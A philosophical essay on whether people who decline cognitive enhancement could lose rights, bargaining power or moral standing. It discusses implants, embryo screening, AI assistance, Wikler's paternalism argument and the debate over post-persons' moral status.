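# The political standing of people who decline cognitive enhancement

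## What declining enhancement could cost a person politically

Cognitive enhancement means using a drug, an implant, a genetic change or some other intervention to raise a person's mental ability above what is ordinary for humans. Treatment aims only to repair an illness or injury. The same drug can be used for both. Ritalin treats students who have attention deficit disorder, and it lets students without the disorder revise for longer in the evening. Philosophers argued about enhancement long before much of it was possible, mostly about safety, fairness to people who cannot pay, and whether altering human nature is wrong in itself. They have written less about people who could have an enhancement and decline it. If most of their fellow citizens come to think faster and remember more, do those who declined keep their political standing, meaning their recognised place as equal members of the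 community, with rights, a vote and a claim to be heard?

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama asked what would become of political rights once we can "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". The image reverses a line by Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1826 that the mass of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, traces Fukuyama's fear to the reasoning that rights and dignity depend on human nature, and human nature depends on genes, so changing genes endangers rights. Bognar rejects the middle step as a folk belief about genetics.

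Bognar also doubts Fukuyama's picture of some people being bred to serve others. A tyrant who wanted workers or soldiers would find it cheaper and quicker to build machines, which need no upbringing and do not rebel. This is a good objection, but it offers little comfort, because if machines do the work, the powerful have no use for the people who would have served them, and those people have little to bargain with.

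### Decliners and other unenhanced people

Decliners are unenhanced people who could have cognitive enhancement but refuse it. Others are unenhanced because they cannot afford it or live where nobody offers it, and most writing about inequality is about them. The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans*, a bioethics briefing from about 2016, warns of an "under-enhanced underclass" if only the wealthy get access. A government can deal with that problem by subsidizing enhancement, but a subsidy doesn't help people who refuse it.

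Bognar imagines a liberal democracy in which genetic enhancements are safe, effective, affordable and voluntary, and the state may even subsidise them, so people go without only if they decline. But many people don't trust the enhancements. The science is hard to follow, a few large companies dominate the market, and the government's close involvement makes suspicious people more suspicious. Many also feel that nature is kind and technology is not, and most people weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. Politicians then win votes by appealing to this resistance. Over time the enhanced grow healthier and more intelligent, cooperate more with each other and get richer. The prospects of those who refused shrink, and they become an underclass even though nobody excluded them.

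Bognar assumes that the enhancements are unquestionably good for those who take them, which makes anyone who refuses them mistaken by definition. Real people may have better reasons to refuse. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, list several for implants: an intruder might read or tamper with a user's neural data, a bank might cut off someone's money over a misread intention to gamble, and a patient depends on the manufacturer staying in business. Other people will refuse for reasons of religion or identity. These reasons matter politically because a government will probably respond with persuasion or pressure if it attributes a refusal to ignorance, but may grant an exemption if it sees the refusal as a matter of conscience.

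The definition of a person who declines enhancement is harder to apply to children. When parents turn down genetic enhancement for a future child, that child grows up unenhanced without having declined anything.

People whom AI systems outperform form another group, which includes both enhanced and unenhanced people. Someone who accepted every brain implant on trial in 2026 would still belong to it. Some of the political standing that people who decline enhancement could lose is therefore at risk because of AI, and accepting an implant would not protect it.

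### What exists in late 2026

Brain implants remain experimental medical devices. In late November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to begin a pivotal trial in patients with ALS, a progressive disease that destroys voluntary movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants so far. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, which lets paralysed people work a computer but does not restore movement or natural speech. Neuralink's competitors are at a similar point. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*,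 describes the most advanced companies as moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

Brain implants are still a long way from enhancing healthy people. Gordon and Seth note that paralysed patients communicated through an implant at 15 words a minute in 2021 and 78 in 2023, which is still about half the speed of ordinary speech. The best probes at the time of their essay had around 1,000 electrodes, each picking up a few neurons, so they recorded fewer than one in a million of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. Gordon and Seth expect that near-term enhancement may amount to little more than controlling phone apps, which healthy people can already do by hand. But Neuralink promises in its mission statement to "unlock human potential tomorrow", and its rival Synchron also names enhancement as a longer-term possibility.

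Companies already sell genetic selection for intelligence. Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by adding up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000, and Nucleus Genomics sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000 (D'Agostino 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). A sample report card in the Nucleus app lists "IQ: +2 points" between eye colour and body mass index. Nucleus also says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*).

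*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that paying for embryo selection would buy about 6 IQ points in the best case. The essay assumes a genetic score that explains 14 per cent of the variation in IQ, the estimated maximum from a large study of siblings, and a choice among ten healthy embryos, which is also optimistic. Only half of a population's genetic variation appears among the children of one couple, so the predictable standard deviation among their embryos is 15 × √(0.14 ÷ 2), or about 4 IQ points, where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 4 is roughly 6. The score actually available when the essay appeared explained 4.9 per cent, which gives between 3 and 4 points by the same calculation. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests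 taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. That is more than the essay's 6 points, but Nucleus may be comparing the top embryo with the bottom one. In a set of ten, that gap is on average twice the gap between the highest and the mean, so the gain over a random pick would be about 7 points. Scores have also improved since the essay, so its 6 points is less of an upper limit.

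In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) called polygenic embryo screening unproven and told clinics to keep it to supervised research (ASRM, 2025). Its ethics committee wrote in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody should use the test to select for traits like IQ. In September 2026, the US advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its screening, including for IQ, and the company said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Editing an embryo's genes could in principle go much further than choosing among embryos, but the Columbia University geneticist who led the most accurate attempt so far, published in June, says it is not ready for reproductive use.

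A gain of six or seven IQ points for the children of people who can spend $40,000 does not create a ruling class. But *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Saying yes in a survey is easier than going through IVF, but these results suggest that if embryo screening became more effective and affordable, people who decline it could find themselves in the minority.

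Drugs have done less than their reputation suggests. For years, students have taken Ritalin and Adderall without a prescription, and the Hastings Center judged the effects relatively modest and short-lasting. It added that improving one mental function can impair another.

AI assistance is the only boost to mental work that is both large and widespread. When the Hastings Center published its briefing, the striking news in AI was that a computer could beat people at Go. A decade later, anyone with a phone can ask an AI system to write, translate, program or analyse, and it matches or beats a trained professional on many such tasks.

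### Whether using an AI assistant is enhancement

Philosophers who hold the "extended mind" view think a person's cognition can include objects outside the skull. Gordon and Seth give notebooks and mobile phones as the usual examples. If a notebook can be part of someone's memory, an assistant they consult all day can be part of their reasoning, and using it gives them a better mind than they had before. An implant would differ only in being more immediate and direct.

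The Hastings Center reserves the word "enhancement" for interventions on a person, internal or worn. When engineers improve a device but leave its user unchanged, it speaks of "enhancement by proxy." Checking what a person can still do without the device is a weak test of this distinction, since a drug also wears off and a surgeon can remove an implant. A more serious difference is who does the thinking. A notebook returns what its owner wrote in it, but an AI assistant can produce an argument that its user could not have constructed and cannot check. The work has then improved, but the user's ability has not. Much therefore depends on how people use the assistant. A lawyer who uses it to find weaknesses in her draft is in a different position from one who signs whatever it writes.

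If enhancement includes AI assistance, every large office already has people who decline it; otherwise the term applies to hardly anyone outside fertility clinics. The Hastings Center expects that in most societies nobody will impose enhancement, but that people will have little choice once those around them use it to get ahead. Once employers, schools and public offices set deadlines that assume everyone has an AI assistant, people who refuse one will be at a disadvantage, whether or not it counts as enhancement.

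### Rights, bargaining power and agency

Fukuyama asked about rights, but people who decline enhancement could also lose bargaining power or agency. They could lose any one of the three and keep the others. Legal rights are what the law guarantees a person, such as the vote, property, a hearing in court and the power to refuse medical treatment. Bargaining power is what a group can obtain from others because it can withhold or threaten something they need, such as its labour, its taxes or its willingness to fight. Agency is a person's ability to understand and influence the decisions that govern their life.

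A person who declines enhancement could keep all her legal rights but have almost no bargaining power or agency. Suppose a bookkeeper refuses both an implant and an AI assistant. She can still vote, own her house and sue. But every employer has given its accounts to software, so a strike by all the country's bookkeepers would stop nothing. Then the county rewrites its property tax. The draft runs to thousands of pages, the county and the developers have AI systems that exchange amendments overnight, and public comment closes within a week. She can speak for three minutes at the hearing, but she cannot tell which clause will raise her bill.

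Her refusal explains only some of this. She would have lost the job even if she had used an assistant, because the software replaced assisted bookkeepers too. The hearing is different, because an assistant could have read the draft and found the clause. It is less clear whether that would have restored her agency. She would have had more influence, but she would have had to trust a summary she could not verify.

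A person can also have economic bargaining power without a vote. A foreign surgeon may be unable to vote in the country where she works, yet a hospital short of surgeons will raise her pay and work to secure her visa.

People who decline enhancement could lose rights, bargaining power or agency, each for different reasons. Some philosophical arguments challenge their rights directly. These include Daniel Wikler's, on which a smarter majority might be entitled to restrict everyone else's freedom, and the suggestion that enhanced "post-persons" would have a higher moral status than ordinary people. Economic change leaves their formal rights intact but reduces their bargaining power when AI does the work that others used to need from people. Even without hostile arguments or job losses, they can lose agency because public business becomes too fast and complicated to follow.

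No society has yet had an enhanced class, so nobody can observe how one would treat people who declined to join it, and thought experiments such as Bognar's depend heavily on their stipulations. The evidence has to come from people whose situation partly resembled that of decliners. Some were weaker than those who governed them, like workers without a vote or the subjects of oil-rich monarchies. Officials judged others less able and took away their vote by court order or literacy test. Others, like the Amish and many Deaf people, refused a technology that the majority considered an obvious good.

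## Whether a smarter majority could justly restrict ordinary people's freedom

Paternalism means restricting people's freedom for their own good. Liberal societies mostly reject it for adults but still practise it on some. A court can stop a man with advanced dementia from selling his house and appoint a guardian to manage his money. In his 2009 chapter *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether an enhanced majority could treat today's normal adults the same way, and answered, "In a word: yes." The economist Robin Hanson published the central passages in *Future Incompetence*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

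### Wikler's argument

Wikler begins with a farm and a city. People with mild intellectual disabilities (he uses the older word "retarded") often do not seem slow to themselves on certain farms, but they do as soon as they move to the city. Their minds are the same in both places. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and people who cannot cope there need supervision and lose some of their rights. His argument has four premises:

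1. A society may limit the freedom of people who cannot safely run their own affairs, in order to protect them.
2. Whether people can run their own affairs depends on how hard their surroundings are to manage, as well as on their abilities.
3. An enhanced majority might create surroundings that an adult of normal ability today could not manage.
4. Nobody has a right to surroundings that he or she can manage.

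If all four are true, an enhanced majority could build a world too hard for ordinary adults and then restrict their freedom on grounds that ordinary adults accept today. Wikler says that humane governments leave the people they restrict as much choice as is safe, and he imagines the enhanced acting from the same motive.

He ends by asking whether we should distrust people who appoint themselves guardians, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet". Readers who reject the conclusion by denying that incompetence justifies restriction, or by claiming a right to manageable surroundings, have to extend the same protection to people with intellectual disabilities now.

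### A loan that becomes harder to sign

Suppose a standard home loan has ten clauses that can cost a borrower dearly if she misreads them, and an ordinary adult has a 0.5 per cent chance of misreading each one, independently of the others. Her chance of misreading at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Suppose courts accept that as a normal risk of adult life and appoint a guardian only when the chance exceeds 10 per cent. A borrower with a mild intellectual disability has a 5 per cent chance of misreading each clause, and so about a 40 per cent chance of misreading at least one. A guardian therefore signs for him.

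Suppose most people have an enhancement that makes them ten times as reliable. Lenders then introduce a hundred-clause loan that adjusts payments to the borrower's health, income and plans, saving each borrower $1,000.

| Borrower | Chance of misreading one clause | Chance of a serious mistake, ten clauses | Chance of a serious mistake, hundred clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild intellectual disability | 5% | 40% | 99% |
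| Ordinary adult | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Enhanced adult | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

Enhanced borrowers now run the 5 per cent risk that ordinary adults used to run. The ordinary borrower has the same abilities as before, but her risk has risen to 39 per cent, almost exactly the risk at which the disabled borrower was placed under a guardian. The numbers are invented, but the same effect arises whenever a task gets longer or more complicated as most people get better at it. The court considered only how often she would go wrong and never compared her with the enhanced.

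Higher stakes could also lead courts to judge ordinary people incompetent, even if contracts became no more complex. Some bioethicists think a person needs more competence to make a riskier choice, a "sliding scale" that *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco, 2002) argues against. If loans came to put a borrower's whole pension at risk, and courts using a sliding scale cut the tolerated chance of a mistake from 10 per cent to 3, the ordinary borrower would fail the competence test even for the old ten-clause loan.

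### How much competence depends on surroundings

Anthropologists and sociologists have found support for Wikler's claim about farm and city. The essays in *Questions of Competence* examine how people in the United States, England, Wales, Greece, Greenland, Uganda and Belize classify each other as competent or incompetent, and the contributors conclude that intellectual disability varies in important respects between cultures. But this variation could partly reflect attitudes, since some communities may be more patient than others with the same failures.

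Taxes are a more direct example. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues cite an estimate that completing a US tax return takes an IQ of around 90, which puts it beyond more than 20 per cent of adults. A simpler form would make many of them competent to complete it. Nobody proposes appointing guardians for these adults, who pay a preparer, use software or ask a relative. So a society can make a task too hard for millions of people and respond with help, without restricting their rights. Their numbers and their ability to vote may matter, though, and a small minority might get less consideration.

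Everyday life can also become more mentally demanding within one lifetime. Eureka Street's *Puncturing Australia's cult of the mind* (2012) observed that online banking and shopping leave each user with a "hidden burden of knowledge, memory, and comprehension". More than half a million Australians had an intellectual disability at the time.

But a more advanced society is easier in some ways. One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that a modern person dropped into the eighteenth century might be a lot hungrier than an eighteenth-century person brought to today. That seems right, since supermarkets and antibiotics make some mistakes less dangerous. An enhanced majority might likewise make life safer for everyone while writing contracts that ordinary people can't understand. Nobody knows which of these effects would be larger, and the third premise is a forecast about that.

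### Restricting less, or restricting nobody

*The Duty Against Paternalism* rejects Wikler's starting point. Liberals have usually held that a defective choice needs no protection, because they value autonomy and only rational creatures can be autonomous. The essay argues that they should instead value freedom, which children, animals and people judged incompetent can also have, and that respecting a person's freedom means intervening only with her consent. On this view, both the ordinary borrower and the disabled one may sign whatever they like. Strictly applied, it would also let a man with dementia sell his house to a stranger for a tenth of its value, which most people will not accept.

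A more modest reply keeps paternalism but limits its scope. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can leave people freer without giving up needed protection. Under such an arrangement, the ordinary borrower could not sign a hundred-clause loan on her own, but she could still vote, marry and refuse surgery, so she would lose much less than Wikler's conclusion suggests. Still, if the majority redesigned leases, insurance, pensions and medical consent forms in turn, she could lose a great deal of freedom through restrictions that each looked small.

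### Equal freedom above a minimum

Most liberals would defend ordinary people's freedom with the threshold view, which holds that everyone above a minimum level of ability has equal rights, however far others exceed it. The view has roots in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, takes from Mill the principle that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him. Mill made an exception for children and others who still need looking after, but he required only "any tolerable amount of common sense and experience" of everyone else.

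In *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), Michael Gentzel of West Chester University uses classical liberalism to answer Wikler. Gentzel argues that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability, because being less able than someone else is different from being incompetent. Gentzel concludes that classical liberalism could help protect people who would otherwise lose their rights in an enhanced society.

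Present practice fits Gentzel's view. A brilliant judge's intelligence gives her no authority over a plumber's savings. Even childhood, the main exception, fits the threshold view. Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* describes an imaginary people, the Namuh, divided into the strong, knowledgeable Tluda and the weak, ignorant Dlihc. The names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards, and the example shows that one class of people already rules another on grounds of superior ability. But this rule ends at a fixed age, so an eighteen-year-old is free of her parents' authority even if she knows far less than they do.

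Another reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that rationality, unlike processing speed, presumably has an upper limit. Guardians are supposed to make up for a lack of rationality, so each new generation of enhanced people would have a weaker case for ruling the one before. This may hold for some decisions, but it would not hold for the loan, where the ordinary borrower reasons well about each clause and gets into trouble because there are a hundred of them.

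All this counts against a majority that claims authority merely for being smarter, but Wikler's majority can instead point to the 39 per cent. Whether the threshold view protects the borrower depends on what its minimum measures. If it measures whether a person can manage her actual surroundings, the hundred-clause loan has moved her below it. Bognar writes that people's differences should not affect their legal and political equality as long as they can participate in social and political life, but an enhanced majority could leave others unable to participate.

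Alternatively, the minimum could be a fixed set of capacities, such as understanding that a choice is one's own, weighing reasons and keeping to a plan. Ordinary adults would then stay above it whatever enhancements anyone builds, and Gentzel's conclusion would hold. But a defender of the fixed minimum must explain why someone who makes a ruinous mistake 39 per cent of the time should be left to make it, when the courts protected a man who made one 40 per cent of the time. Mill would answer that running one's own life has value even when one runs it badly. That is a respectable answer, but it is little help to a borrower who has lost her house and needs a loan she can read, or someone to help her read it.

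### Whether the majority owes others a manageable world

Wikler's denial of a right to a manageable world is narrower than it first looks. He says that nobody has a right to self-determination that would "rule out all configurations" of society that disadvantage less talented people. This is easy to accept, since such a right would give the least able person a veto over nearly everything. But it does not follow that the majority may choose any configuration it likes, because it could still have a duty to avoid or offset a disadvantage when doing so would require little sacrifice.

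Suppose a serious mistake on the loan costs a borrower $10,000. Moving from ten clauses to a hundred raises an enhanced borrower's expected losses by about $440, so after the $1,000 saving she is $560 better off. It raises an ordinary borrower's expected losses by about $3,450, so after the same saving she is $2,450 worse off. If ninety of every hundred borrowers are enhanced, they gain about $50,000 in total and the other ten lose about $25,000. The hundred-clause loan produces a net gain as long as unenhanced people make up less than about 19 per cent of borrowers.

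But lenders could also continue to sell the ten-clause loan. Enhanced borrowers would keep their $560, ordinary borrowers would be as well off as before, and the only cost would be maintaining a second form. Ordinary borrowers would then not need a guardian. Wikler says humane governments restrict choice no more than they must, so such a government would have no reason to appoint one.

This solution will not always be available, because a country can have two kinds of loan but hardly two criminal codes or two air traffic control systems. Where everyone has to use the same system, people who find it too hard need support. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Wikler had set up a straw man. Adults with disabilities, the reader wrote, already vote, marry and have careers in a complicated world when they have the support they need, and "do not want society to regress to accommodate them".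 In one form of this support, which lawyers call supported decision-making, a person gets help but still makes the decision.

Ordinary adults depend on support too. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, note that one could count literacy, notepads and organisations as enhancements, and that nobody could survive with none of them. So courts cannot treat needing help as proof of incompetence without declaring everyone incompetent.

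Decliners also face the objection that they could manage the new world if they accepted enhancement. DRZE's *Two-tier society* suggests that a liberal society might regard their disadvantage as self-inflicted and therefore not unjust, and compares them to people who refuse to use mobile phones. Bognar reaches a similar view through luck egalitarianism, the theory that inequality is unjust when it comes from people's circumstances rather than their choices. He reasons that if enhancement is a personal choice, the state has no duty of justice to compensate people who refuse it.

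Treating refusal as a choice weakens the case for both helping people who refuse enhancement and appointing guardians for them. A mountaineer who understands the danger may climb without a rope, and a competent adult who foresaw that she would misread more contracts can likewise say that she accepted that risk. A majority could consistently reply that she was competent to refuse the enhancement but is incompetent to sign the loan, but it would then be overruling her about a risk she had knowingly taken. Bognar also argues against treating the refusal itself as a sign of incompetence. He argues that even people who refuse because they avoid the evidence are choosing voluntarily, and that officials who declared them incompetent would soon be coercing them. People whose parents declined on their behalf made no choice, however, so by luck egalitarian standards they have a full claim to help.

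### Who decides where the line falls

After quoting extracts from Wikler, Hanson asked whether people who think their superior minds justify ruling others would accept being ruled by future people with greatly enhanced minds. A paternalist who says no looks hypocritical, but one reader pointed out that hypocrisy does not make an argument wrong. Another said he would welcome rule by a benevolent artificial superintelligence because he expected to live longer and more happily under it. A third, more usefully, questioned whether a guardian with a better mind would really know another person's interests.

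The majority also has a conflict of interest. In the loan example, enhanced people gain from the redesign, elect the legislators who set the 10 per cent line, and would probably supply the guardians. Wikler supposes that they mean well, but even well-meaning people can misjudge a question when one answer saves them money.

Jefferson and colleagues are more hopeful about enhanced citizens. They argue that cognitive enhancement could increase civic virtue, the qualities people need to be good citizens. They cite research in which better-informed citizens tend to be more tolerant and more active in politics, and they think education causes some of this. They also consider the worry that an enhanced group would use its skill to manipulate politics for its own benefit. They reply that governments could spread enhancement evenly, that smarter people tend to cooperate more, and that groups often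 share interests, such as a well-run economy.

Distributing enhancement evenly does not help people who decline it, and the two groups' interests conflict in a case like the loan, where one group gains $560 per person from a change that costs the other $2,450. The evidence about tolerance comes from differences within the ordinary human range, and Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that people can use greater intelligence to serve their prejudices. To the objection that smarter scientists would create harder policy problems, leaving voters no better able to keep up, they reply that this is a good reason for voters to enhance themselves too. A person who declined would then face policy problems that she was less able to understand.

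Unenhanced people would not be neutral judges either. If they were in the majority, they might ban the hundred-clause loan, and the ban would cost every enhanced borrower $560. Bognar points out that they could even become the dominant group. One solution is to judge the arrangement by a rule that neither group wrote for this dispute. John Rawls's difference principle, which Bognar applies to enhancement, allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. A market with only the long loan fails that test, but one with both loans would pass if enhanced borrowers gave up part of their gain to make the short loan cheaper.

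### The premise that carries the most weight

Wikler's conclusion depends most on the claim that nobody is owed surroundings they can manage. Nearly everyone accepts some paternalism, and competence depends partly on how people design a task, as tax returns show. An enhanced majority could build a world that ordinary adults can't manage, though it is uncertain whether it would. Even if it did, ordinary adults would keep their freedom if the majority had a duty to keep simpler versions of tasks available or pay for help.

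Researchers can measure how much such a duty would require, though no experiment can prove that it exists. They could give ordinary adults a hundred-clause contract to read alone, with a human adviser, and with software. If help brought their error rate back down to about 5 per cent, protecting them would not require taking the decision away from them. Banks that still offer branches and paper statements could report what it costs to serve customers who do not want the newer system.

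Guardianship records could test whether Wikler's mechanism is already at work. As banking and public services moved online, courts may have begun to appoint guardians for people whose abilities had not changed but who could no longer manage alone. If so, people are already losing rights because daily life has become harder. If the number of appointments stayed level because relatives, charities and clerks stepped in, then restricting people's freedom when life gets harder is a political choice that a majority could decline to make.

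## Whether enhanced minds would count for more than ordinary people

Wikler's enhanced majority restricts ordinary adults for their own good, so it still cares about their welfare. Some philosophers have considered a worse possibility, that enhanced people would matter more. Moral status is how much a being matters morally for its own sake, including how hard it is to justify sacrificing it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status as including a very strong presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it. Most people think ordinary adults have full status and sheep have less. A post-person is a hypothetical being with higher status than an ordinary person. If post-persons are possible, a woman who declined enhancement could keep all her abilities but drop from the highest moral status to the second highest.

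A legislature could keep giving enhanced and unenhanced people the same rights. But if its members came to believe that the enhanced were post-persons, with a higher moral status than ordinary people, they would have a reason to stop, and the unenhanced would have lost their best argument for equal rights.

### Respect and interests

The philosopher Allen Buchanan started much of the dispute with *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), in which he contrasted two models of moral status. On the respect model, which descends from Immanuel Kant, a being has the status of a person if it can act on reasons and take part in mutual accountability, which means answering to others for its actions and holding them to account for theirs. On the interests model, which Buchanan associates with utilitarians, a being's status depends on how much it has at stake. Because interests vary along a continuum,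 there is no sharp line between people and animals on this model.

Buchanan tentatively prefers the respect model because it supports the idea that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status, which he calls the moral equality assumption. This applies the threshold view to moral worth instead of legal freedom. Greater powers of reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and few conclude that better reasoners matter more. Buchanan also points out that nobody has explained what a higher threshold would require.

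### Agar's argument that higher statuses are possible

Nicholas Agar replied in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012) that a threshold of moral status need not be the highest one. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong thresholds, above which no improvement raises a being's status, and weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar gives the example of an intermediate Spanish class, whose students vary a good deal but stay in the same class until they improve enough to join the advanced one. The equality of all human persons is compatible with a strong threshold, but also with a weak one that everyone alive has passed without improving enough to reach a higher status.

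Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, adds an argument from the philosopher Stan Husi. If losing some amount of rationality can drop a being below the threshold and greatly reduce its moral status, it seems odd that gaining the same amount should not raise its status at all. But many sensible rules work this way, such as the rule that a driver who passes the test easily gets the same licence as one who barely passes.

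Agar next explains why nobody can describe a higher status. If status depends on a cognitive capacity, beings who lack that capacity will not properly understand it, just as nobody really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem without being able to carry out the main steps of the proof. He therefore recommends deferring to sincere beings with better minds, as he does when he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians say so, even though it still seems absurd to him.

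Agar uses an inductive argument to predict what such beings would conclude. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit. Since the known part of its range already includes three statuses, it would be surprising if the endless part above included no others. Agar considers this argument stronger than the one behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because it extrapolates from three cases rather than from a single inhabited planet.

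The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, among others, has doubted Agar's case, and the induction does look weak because it rests on only three cases. Each step up in status also came with a new kind of capacity. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and people, unlike sheep, can give reasons. The pattern suggests that another new kind of capacity might bring another status, but not that more memory or faster reasoning would.

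Deferring to superior minds is also riskier on questions of moral status than in mathematics. A student can check a proof that 0.999… equals 1, and the mathematician gains nothing by persuading her. Enhanced people would gain a great deal by persuading others that they matter more, and on Agar's account nobody else could follow their reasoning. Agar requires them to be sincere, but people can sincerely hold false beliefs that benefit them, as many aristocrats did about the superiority of noble blood.

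### What ordinary people would stand to lose

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, Jeff McMahan (2009) doubts that anyone is strictly inviolable. Most people accept that it could be right to kill one innocent person if nothing else would stop the murder of a very large number. McMahan supposes that the number is about a thousand. He imagines "supra-persons", his name for post-persons, whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and can have better lives. It might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to be justified.

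On these numbers ordinary people would lose little, because their protection would fall by a tenth, in emergencies that almost nobody faces. Agar expects a much larger loss, because he thinks post-persons could also sacrifice ordinary people for "supreme opportunities", large benefits that nobody can secure otherwise. Scientists may not perform lethal experiments on people, however many patients would benefit, but they do perform them on rhesus monkeys. Post-persons might have diseases of their own, and ordinary people would be ideal research subjects because the two groups would be closely related.

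Whether post-persons could justifiably experiment on ordinary people depends on why people are exempt from such experiments now. They may be exempt because they can reason, which would still be true after post-persons arrived, or because nobody outranks them, which would not. Agar prefers the second explanation because higher beings may use lower ones in every other case, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or test drugs on monkeys. But these examples fit either explanation, since carrots and monkeys both lack practical reason and have a lower status than the beings that benefit. Ordinary people in a world of post-persons would be the first beings who could reason and were also outranked.

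Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly and take only what their status entitled them to. Ordinary people could therefore complain only about whoever had created the post-persons, not about the post-persons themselves. He does not expect ordinary people to get much in return, since no doctor would give a new Parkinson's treatment to a monkey ahead of a human patient, even if monkeys had suffered in its development. He concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong. Nobody has a duty to bring such needy beings into existence, and a moderate probability of very bad consequences is enough reason to hold back, as it is with greenhouse gas emissions.

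### DeGrazia's doubts about respect

The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that the respect model might not protect ordinary people against everything enhancement could produce, though Buchanan hoped it would. DeGrazia imagines a genetically enhanced population in 2145. Its members learn ten or twelve languages, notice their own biases, make sound moral judgements under stress, and so rarely act against their better judgement that they regard anyone who does as ill. They debate whether they have a higher status than everyone else. DeGrazia is unsure which side would be right, but he thinks they would have about as much justification for claiming higher status as people have for ranking themselves above animals.

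A defender of the respect model can say that ordinary people are still accountable for what they do, and animals are not. DeGrazia answers that a trained dog is slightly accountable too, since its owner can expect it to come when called. Under the respect model, the dog still ranks lower because the gap in accountability is so large, and post-persons could argue that ordinary people rank below them for the same reason.

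In Buchanan's view, if a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, and they need a special justification to coerce it. He could not see how having more of this capacity, however much more, could matter as much morally as having it at all. His view seems right when we compare ordinary people with dogs. An owner trains her dog without explaining herself to it, but an enhanced official could explain a decision to an ordinary citizen, slowly if necessary, and the citizen could find a flaw in it.

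DeGrazia leans towards the interests model. He considers a sinking lifeboat with four people and a dog, where everyone will drown unless one of them goes overboard. Even defenders of animals would throw the dog overboard, but they can explain this by the dog having less to lose by dying, rather than by its having a lower status. If all sentient beings have equal status, post-persons cannot have a higher status than ordinary people.

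Equal moral status might not help ordinary people much, though. As Douglas has pointed out, post-persons could have more and stronger interests, and so a claim to more. Suppose a hospital has one donor liver, which would give an ordinary patient twenty more years and a post-person two hundred. If the hospital compares only what each has at stake, the post-person gets the liver and the ordinary patient dies, even though they have equal moral status.

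### Whether a loss of protection makes enhancement wrong

Agar's conclusion requires that ordinary people suffer a loss and that nothing makes up for it, either to them or to the world. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible, but he disputes both parts of the second requirement.

He begins with Agar's comparison to rhesus monkeys, which are probably worse off because humans exist. But humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar has assumed that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. A fair comparison would be with a world where humans treated monkeys only as morality allows. If morality requires generous compensation for harm, monkeys in that world might be no worse off than if humans didn't exist, and ordinary people might be no worse off alongside post-persons.

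Douglas then supposes that ordinary people would be worse off after all. He asks the reader to imagine a world with all the existing animals but no people, and an observer who can create people. Creating them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not clear that the observer should refuse. If post-persons would have even richer lives, the value of those lives might outweigh the harm to ordinary people. The case for creating post-persons is stronger if they are existing people who have accepted enhancement, because those people would gain protection from sacrifice. Elsewhere Douglas has argued that even if ordinary people lost some immunity from harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse.

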